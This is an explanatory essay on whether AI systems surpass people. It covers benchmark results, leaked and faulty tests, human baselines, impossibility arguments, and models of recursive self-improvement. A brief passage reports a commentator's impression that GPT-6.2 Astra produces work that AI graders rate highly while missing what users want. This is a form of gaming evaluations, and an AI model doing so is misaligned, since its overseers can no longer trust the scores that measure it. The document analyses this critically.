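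Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness while Astra's did not, and TNW admits there that it had made the same faulty comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

Researchers quoted by Live Science in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers can't use the adapter. That objection matters for ranking companies, but the adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter provides only general memory features, and it helped on nearly everything. By contrast, a harness built for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on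 another.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Machines have therefore overtaken ordinary members of the public at learning games of this kind, but they are still more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while a person cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Like chess and Go, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

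### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the hardest set, Tier 4, to resemble problems from their own research, and a program can check each answer. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, or 42 of the 43. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September that Astra then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

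No group of people has taken Tier 4 under the same conditions. The closest thing to a human baseline is a contest Epoch held in 2025 with other FrontierMath problems. About 40 mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The teams would surely have solved more if they had been given weeks.

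Mathematicians specialise, so probably no individual could answer nearly all of Tier 4. Astra can almost certainly solve a wider range of these problems than any individual, but it may not be better than each problem's author in that author's own field. Because the benchmark supplies the questions, it also doesn't test the ability to find questions worth asking, which is a large part of a mathematician's skill.

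### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people do them to see how long they take. Where nobody has done a task, it estimates the time. It then runs each AI system on all of them and fits a curve to the results:

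$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{k}$$

- $p$ is the system's chance of completing a task.
- $t$ is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is 1, so $p$ is 50%.
- $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If $k$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be a quarter as long as at 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of less than ten minutes. METR found a gap of about this size in March 2025, when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is useful for tracking progress, but a much shorter one is more relevant to an employer who needs reliable work.

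METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. Correcting an error in March lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

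That warning follows from how the curve is fitted. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take people 16 hours, there are only 20 of them, and the system's results on those tasks determine the curve. With $k$ equal to 1, a system that completes 14 of the 20 has an estimated horizon of 37 hours, and one that completes 18 has an estimated horizon of 144 hours. Completing four more tasks raises the estimate almost fourfold, and both estimates are longer than any task the system attempted. Longer tasks would help, but paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

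METR published an update on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

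In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that METR's time-horizon chart is badly misleading about real work. He cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google, where employees' actual tasks were messier and AI's time horizons much shorter. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

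Real tasks are better evidence about economic replacement than a fixed set of test problems, but worse evidence of a trend, because employees decide which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the systems improve. The measured horizon would then rise slowly even if the systems were improving quickly.

### Paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested AI on work from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks and supplied their own finished work. Other professionals in the same occupation compared that work with an AI system's without knowing which was which. The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

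About a month after GDPval appeared, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), with a very different result. They collected 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

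In late 2025, AI matched professionals nearly half the time on GDPval but almost never on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer, and many required drawings, video or three-dimensional models. GDPval's tasks came with all the necessary files and instructions, and most required only a document. Developers have since replaced the tested systems several times, so the 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't indicate how current AI would score. Still, the difference between the two results is a reason not to infer that a system can do a job because it produces good documents.

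IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up with longer projects. These newest GDPval figures compare the system only with its predecessor, so they don't show whether either is better or worse than the professionals.

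*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked systems on Epoch's index of general capability. One research organisation's work is a narrow sample, and an AI could fall short of the standard and still be useful under supervision. But if the systems that lead the benchmarks can't meet an employer's standard on real tasks, high benchmark scores are weak evidence that they can replace its staff.

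### Forecasting against people

In a forecasting contest, nobody knows the answers in advance, so they can't be in an AI system's training data. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

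The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to AI systems and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. In October 2025, the superforecasters' average score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, was 0.081 and the best language model's was 0.101 (lower is better). Metaculus, a forecasting website, also found through mid-2025 that its professional forecasters beat the best AI entrants. AI did better against amateurs. In summer 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus contest with several hundred entrants.

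These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't greatly outperform trained forecasters, but the AI systems tested were still behind the forecasters and much weaker than today's. If a current system repeatedly beat professional forecasters by a wide margin, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

### Research without an answer key

Developers often say that AI is beginning to do AI research. Most tests of this claim measure whether a system can improve a number, such as how quickly another program trains. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result. An agent is an AI system that can act over a long period, for example by running programs and browsing the web.

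The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The findings weren't online, so the agent couldn't copy them.

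The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand were too pessimistic on this point, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their reviews and the agents' logs point to poor judgment:

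- **Giving up too early.** One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments.
- **Drawing conclusions that were too broad.** One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.
- **Responding badly to criticism.** Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents added caveats and carried on with the same approach.
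- **Ignoring limits.** Both papers were longer than the conference allows, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. The group includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who already expected AI to progress gradually, but it published the reviews so that others could check them.

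The experiment also had no equivalent human group. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a good researcher with six days might also have written a paper that NeurIPS would reject, as it does most submissions. The experiment therefore shows that the agents fell well short of producing a conference paper, but not how far they fell short of a person with the same deadline. Lack of time probably wasn't the main problem, though, because the agents made their worst decisions in the first hours and didn't use all their resources.

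METR's November update, which is more recent, supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Language models learn from much of the internet, so their training data may include a test's questions and answers. ARC Prize found signs of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. Nobody told the model which number meant which colour, but it used the correct code in its reasoning, so its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

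SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, had a similar weakness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including automatic tests that rejected correct programs.

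Leaked answers make AI look better than it is, while faulty tests make it look worse. OpenAI's figures imply that at least 82 problems, about 16% of the whole set, are faulty. If no correct program could pass the tests for those problems, a perfect programmer would score 84%, and a higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

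Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that AGI is mathematically impossible, treat these faults as a reason to reject benchmark evidence in general. They point to SWE-bench Pro, a newer programming test that draws partly on private code. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They grant that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much leaks raised the older scores.

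Test makers usually keep questions secret so that AI systems can't be trained on them. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 published only 25 games and kept back 110 harder ones with different rules. It uses 55 of those to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and guards the other 55 more closely. A company can still train its systems on thousands of similar games that it makes itself. FrontierMath had a further problem because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch kept some back.

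Unsolved problems are a better test of whether AI is only memorising answers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for decades. If nobody had found a correct proof before, the training data couldn't have contained one. Such successes show that AI can do more than repeat what it has read, and Landgrebe and Smith's complaints about benchmarks don't apply to them. But developers choose which successes to announce. Without knowing how many problems a system tried and failed to solve, we can't calculate its success rate or compare it with that of mathematicians.

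### The people AI is compared with

Researchers usually take more care over the AI half of a comparison than the human half. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found widespread shortcomings in how researchers recruited people, tested them and reported the results. If researchers test a few colleagues, or pay strangers a flat fee to answer dull questions quickly, the resulting "human level" may be far below what people can do.

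The people in these tests differ a lot in motivation and experience. Jones and Bergen's judges had no reward for being right. The ARC-AGI-3 testers earned a bonus for each game, but some still rushed, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus, and the foundation excluded them. A system that beats the ARC-AGI-3 testers has beaten members of the public at something they had never done before, and it might still lose to people with a few weeks of practice. GDPval is a much more demanding comparison because it uses experienced professionals.

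For a fair comparison, people and AI also need the same tools and instructions. In a separate trial, Astra wrote programs to map the ARC-AGI-3 games and search for solutions, while the human testers had worked without a notepad. ARC Prize rightly attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

### Tasks that are easy to score

Nearly all large benchmarks consist of tasks that, like chess and Go, are easy to score. This biases the results, and the way developers train AI makes the bias worse. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Systems therefore improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to test, and a chart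 of benchmark scores will exaggerate how fast they are improving at everything else.

Some researchers use another AI system to mark answers so that they can test more open-ended work. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which these AI markers preferred longer answers and were swayed by citations and formatting. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, that the model solves extremely hard problems, often misses what the user wanted, and seems very good at producing work that AI markers rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect it if developers had trained a system to score well with AI markers.

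The bias may not last. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the system's own reviews of its drafts never recommended acceptance. If AI reviewers can recognise poor research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would reject any paper. Testing them on a mixture of good and bad papers would settle this fairly cheaply.

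### A stronger comparison

A large test could avoid most of these weaknesses. An organisation with no financial ties to AI developers would draw a random sample of about 300 projects that companies, hospitals, courts and laboratories needed done. None would have appeared online. Some would take an afternoon and others three months.

For each project, the organisation would hire three specialists and pay them well enough to try hard. They would use their normal software, and a second group could also use the previous year's AI. The AI system would get the same instructions, files and deadline, a fixed budget, and no help designed for that project. Other specialists would grade all the work without knowing who or what had produced it. The organisation would publish every result, including the failures.

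If the projects took 100 hours on average and specialists cost $100 an hour, the first group would cost $9 million. Most university researchers couldn't afford this, but governments and the larger AI companies could, and they could fund the test without running it themselves.

If one system did better than the typical specialist on most of the projects, including those that took months, it would be hard to deny that machines had overtaken people in general ability. If it also cost less than the second group, AI would be much more likely to replace workers across the economy. If it did better than people on the afternoon projects but still did worse on the long ones year after year, the rise in benchmark scores would mostly reflect progress on short, well-defined tasks.

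## Theoretical arguments for and against surpassing human intelligence

Tests measure what AI can do now, so people also rely on theory to judge how much further it could go. They disagree about whether anything would stop machines at the human level, and about how fast machines would improve once they did AI research themselves. Nearly all of these arguments concern general ability. Applying them to economic replacement or control requires further assumptions, such as that very capable machines would be cheap enough to employ.

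### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

Kelly asked why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. One answer is that many limits on the human brain have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, and its cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible mind fit within these limits.

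Genewein and colleagues add several advantages that digital systems have over brains:

- Engineers can run the same program faster by giving it better hardware. Language models already take in several books in seconds.
- Engineers can enlarge a program's working memory, while a person can hold only a handful of items in mind at once.
- They can copy a program together with everything it has learned, or pause it and restart it on a different machine.
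- Copies can pool what they learn. They can exchange complete records of their experience, and even the adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words.

All of these advantages grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate cautiously that the computing cost of running a given AI system falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. If engineers built a machine that only equalled a person, however expensive it was, they might be able to run millions of copies some years later, each working much faster than a person. The researchers write that it is hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence.

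The argument from copying is stronger for groups of machines than for a single one. A million copies of a program share its weaknesses, as copies of KataGo share its blind spot, and a million people who know no physics would not together design a reactor. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least" when we consider collectives and organisations of AI systems.

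Chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best human players, and the best chess programs are now rated hundreds of points higher than any person. If human ability were close to a natural maximum, we would expect the programs' progress to have slowed near that level. But this shows only that games, where a program can practise without limit, have no ceiling at the human level.

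### Learning from human writing

Language models could surpass human knowledge even though they learn mostly from text that people wrote. A model trained on the writing of millions of authors can combine more knowledge than any single author had. Reinforcement learning also rewards whatever works, whether or not it resembles a human answer. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players, then improved through reinforcement learning until it could beat them.

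Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a subtler limit, which the group calls the abstraction barrier: AI may be able to recombine concepts that people have already formed but not form fundamentally new ones. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today, but with only the science that came before Isaac Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity without the concepts of calculus and universal gravitation. If they are right, individual systems might stall near the human level, though large groups of fast systems could still go far beyond it.

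However, no person living before Newton could have worked out general relativity either. That took generations of people, new instruments and new mathematics. A fairer test would let many copies of the model run experiments and build on each other's results. Researchers could also try a smaller version by training a model on text from before 1900 and checking whether it can work out relativity, although far less text survives from that period.

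Genewein and colleagues accept that superintelligence would face limits. It could not send signals faster than light or compute without using energy. If nobody can simulate an organism accurately, an experiment on it takes as long as the organism takes to grow. Some mathematical problems need more computation than any machine could perform, and some questions cannot be answered by any program. These limits apply to people too, and none seems to lie near the human level. They are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be all-powerful, but not that machines could outperform people.

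### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith (October 2026) hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, so machines could never exceed people in general ability. Their criticisms of benchmarks are a separate matter. They concede that a flawed test can't show that an ability is absent, and they rest the impossibility claim on this argument:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in constant exchange with its surroundings. Such a system keeps changing, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts.
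2. Mathematicians can describe complex systems only partly and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer, however fast, can reproduce the behaviour that people call intelligent.

They don't claim that the mind is anything more than physical. Their point is that nobody can obtain an adequate model of it.

Much of their argument depends on the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, the average roll of a die will be close to 3.5 whether one person rolls 1,000 times or 1,000 people roll once each.

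Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average result of one round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

which looks like a gain of 5%. But a player who goes on playing wins about half the rounds and loses the other half, so wealth changes per round by a factor of about

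$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95,$$

a loss of 5%. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their expected average wealth is about $13,000. A player who wins exactly 50 rounds ends with 52 cents, and about 86% of players lose money. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

An average over many people can therefore be a very poor guide to what will happen to one of them. Landgrebe and Smith make a related point about machine learning. Developers train a system on past examples and assume that future cases will come from the same distribution. But people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so a system that does very well on past examples may fail on the next one.

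This is a real problem for AI, but the gamble doesn't show that it is insoluble. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet it is very easy to model. Its odds never change, a program could estimate them from a few hundred rounds, and two lines of arithmetic are enough to work out what happens to a typical player. Non-ergodicity therefore isn't enough to make a process impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument depends on the further claim that human life contains too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from, which ergodic theory doesn't establish.

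The theory of ideal agents does not require ergodic environments either. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, requires only that some computer could simulate its environment, however much that environment changes. But no computer can run AIXI, so this answers the objection only in principle and does not show that anyone can build a machine that copes with non-ergodic environments.

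### Two replies that Landgrebe and Smith reject

Some defenders of AGI appeal to a theorem about neural networks, the kind of program behind language models. A large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, within a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, a network could match it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find it, and that it assumes the function stays the same.

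Others appeal to physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that this is a conjecture. Even if it is true, simulating a particular brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure.

Both of their answers are good. The theorem and the conjecture don't show that anyone can build AGI. But refuting two arguments for AGI is much easier than showing that AGI is impossible.

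### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

To surpass people, a machine has to get better results than they do, and it can do this without reproducing how they think. A calculator contains no model of a person doing sums, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games.

The weather is a better test of the argument, because Landgrebe and Smith count it among the complex systems that nobody can model fully. Nobody can predict it exactly, but computers forecast it several days ahead far better than a person could by watching the sky. Both the computers and the people they outperform have only partial models. To surpass people in general ability, a machine would need better models than humans have across most cognitive tasks, but those models could still be incomplete.

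Landgrebe and Smith could answer that partial models can't provide the most important ability, which they define as responding adequately to a new situation without preparation. They think the human brain has this ability. But a brain is a finite physical object shaped by evolution and past experience, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model. So a physical system can learn to cope with non-ergodic surroundings, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why an artificial network could not. Engineers' inability to write down the equations isn't a sufficient explanation, because engineers can't write down what current networks have learned either.

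They explain existing successes by treating language models as partial models, which can capture regularities such as most of syntax. This explanation works well for chess, where the rules never change, but less well for conversation. In an earlier paper they argued that AI can't emulate dialogue, because the speakers keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions. Yet GPT-4.5 passed for a person in the Turing test. Five minutes of small talk is a weak test of dialogue, but the result still counts against their argument.

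Landgrebe and Smith also expect machines to fail on sequences absent from their training material. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 games that the benchmark's designers had withheld, and OpenAI reports proofs of open mathematical problems. Games and mathematics have fixed rules, so these results don't refute the argument about open-ended life. But if every task machines master turns out to be regular enough to model, we can't use the argument to predict which tasks they will never do.

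They do propose a test, predicting that machines will fail evaluations that use constantly renewed material and that developers can't optimise for. If AI kept failing such evaluations for many years while improving at everything else, their view would become much more plausible. Their view would be very hard to maintain if a single system matched experienced professionals for years in jobs that kept changing.

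### A model of self-improvement

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement may take more research to find, so whether an explosion follows depends on which effect is stronger.

The economist Charles Jones published a standard model of this race in 1995, for technology in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, applies it to AI. A slightly rearranged version is

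$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

- $A$ is AI capability, measured here by how much research work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips.
- $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate.
- $L$ is the amount of research effort, and $c$ is a constant.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is the return to effort. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. It is lower if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work.
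- $\beta$ (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. Each time $A$ doubles, the same effort produces a growth rate $2^{\beta}$ times smaller.

If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to $A$. Putting $A$ in place of $L$ gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If $\lambda = 1$, this factor is about 0.87 when $\beta = 0.8$, so progress speeds up, and about 1.19 when $\beta = 1.25$, so progress slows down. The table shows the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

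| Increase in capability | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.9 | 5 | 7.3 |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 5.8 | 10 | 24.6 |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 7.2 | 20 | 164 |

Ideas become harder to find in all three columns. When $\beta$ is 0.8, each doubling makes a unit of research 1.74 times less productive, but there are now twice as many units, so progress still speeds up. Diminishing returns therefore prevent acceleration only if $\beta$ is at least as large as $\lambda$.

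When $\beta$ is 0.8, the model reaches infinity after 7.7 years, so it can't predict where real growth would slow down. A thousandfold increase in $A$ means a thousand times as much research work, but that could come from a thousand times as many researchers who are no cleverer than before.

In the slow column, AI improves more and more slowly but would still become about 1,000 times as capable within 25 years. Machines that were already close to human intelligence could therefore surpass it without any acceleration.

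### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, so his objections are about how fast and how far machines would surpass people. They are much weaker as objections to machines surpassing people at all.

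Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. He compares it with a famous 1960 forecast that world population would become infinite in 2026, which came from fitting the same kind of curve to population data. The actual population is a little over eight billion. A curve that fits the past well can still be useless as a forecast, and Thorstad is right to demand a reason to expect the growth to last.

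Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, and companies kept up the pace of progress only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that employing AI researchers would not remove this problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas rather than from who is looking for them.

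He is right about the pond, but his chip example suggests a low value of $\beta$. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold. Researchers had to increase their effort 18-fold to keep the growth rate steady. With $\lambda = 1$, this means that

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 18}{\ln 3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.19$$

This is far below 1. People did the research on chips, and the number of researchers grew slowly. If chips had done all the research instead, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated sharply.

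Genewein and colleagues make a similar reply. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little over a year. The semiconductor industry took four decades to expand its research effort that much. They note that this covers only the thinking part of research, because artificial researchers still have to wait for experiments.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

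That qualification leads to Thorstad's third objection, which is harder to answer. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into this limit when its model Claude wrote more code and people could not review it fast enough.

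AI could take over some of the reviewing, but someone must then be able to tell whether the AI reviews well. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody yet has a quick and reliable way to measure general intelligence above the human level, and without one, a system that tries to improve itself may get worse without anyone noticing. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had the related weakness of judging their own results badly.

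Computing power is another possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. If the number of chips stayed the same, a company with a million artificial researchers would have very long waits to run experiments, and $\lambda$ would be well below 1. Two economists tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

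Thorstad's fourth objection is that growth eventually runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Almost nobody disputes that such limits exist, but their existence doesn't show whether they would stop AI before it surpassed people or long after. Companies can also spend the income from better AI on more chips, as long as investors and local residents allow it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

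### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

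This is a good reason not to treat computing power as a measure of intelligence. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily improves that ratio exponentially. Without a natural unit of intelligence, nobody can say whether its growth is better described as linear or exponential. Steady gains in rating were also enough for chess programs to surpass the world champion.

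Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Turing with an average person, who would have invented nothing like the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. One example can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

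Neither side can settle this by reasoning alone, because it depends on how much improvements in AI speed up AI research, which has to be measured.

### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues turn the model into a test that current data can at least roughly fill in. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if

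$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, equal to $\lambda/\beta$. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so $r$ is about 1.
- $s$ is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Epoch's data suggest about 6.5.
- $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point.

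The condition holds if $u$ is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, adopting Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported their fourfold gain, and the index had risen by 16 points in between. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

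$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or 9% a point. That is below the threshold, so on this estimate the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. To reach 15% a point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

This result could be too high or too low. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4% a point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the figure would have been 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

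Most of the available measurements come from companies with an interest in the result.

| Measurement | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported | About 4-fold | Employees' own estimates, published by Anthropic |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | Workers' own estimates, in a survey by METR |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8-fold | Anthropic's records |
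| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for coding, over six months to July 2026 | Up 100-fold | OpenAI's announcement of a new model |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, February to August 2026 | From under 1% to 26% | Anthropic's index |

The figures for code and computing measure inputs and activity, which can rise much faster than useful results. People's estimates of their own productivity are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

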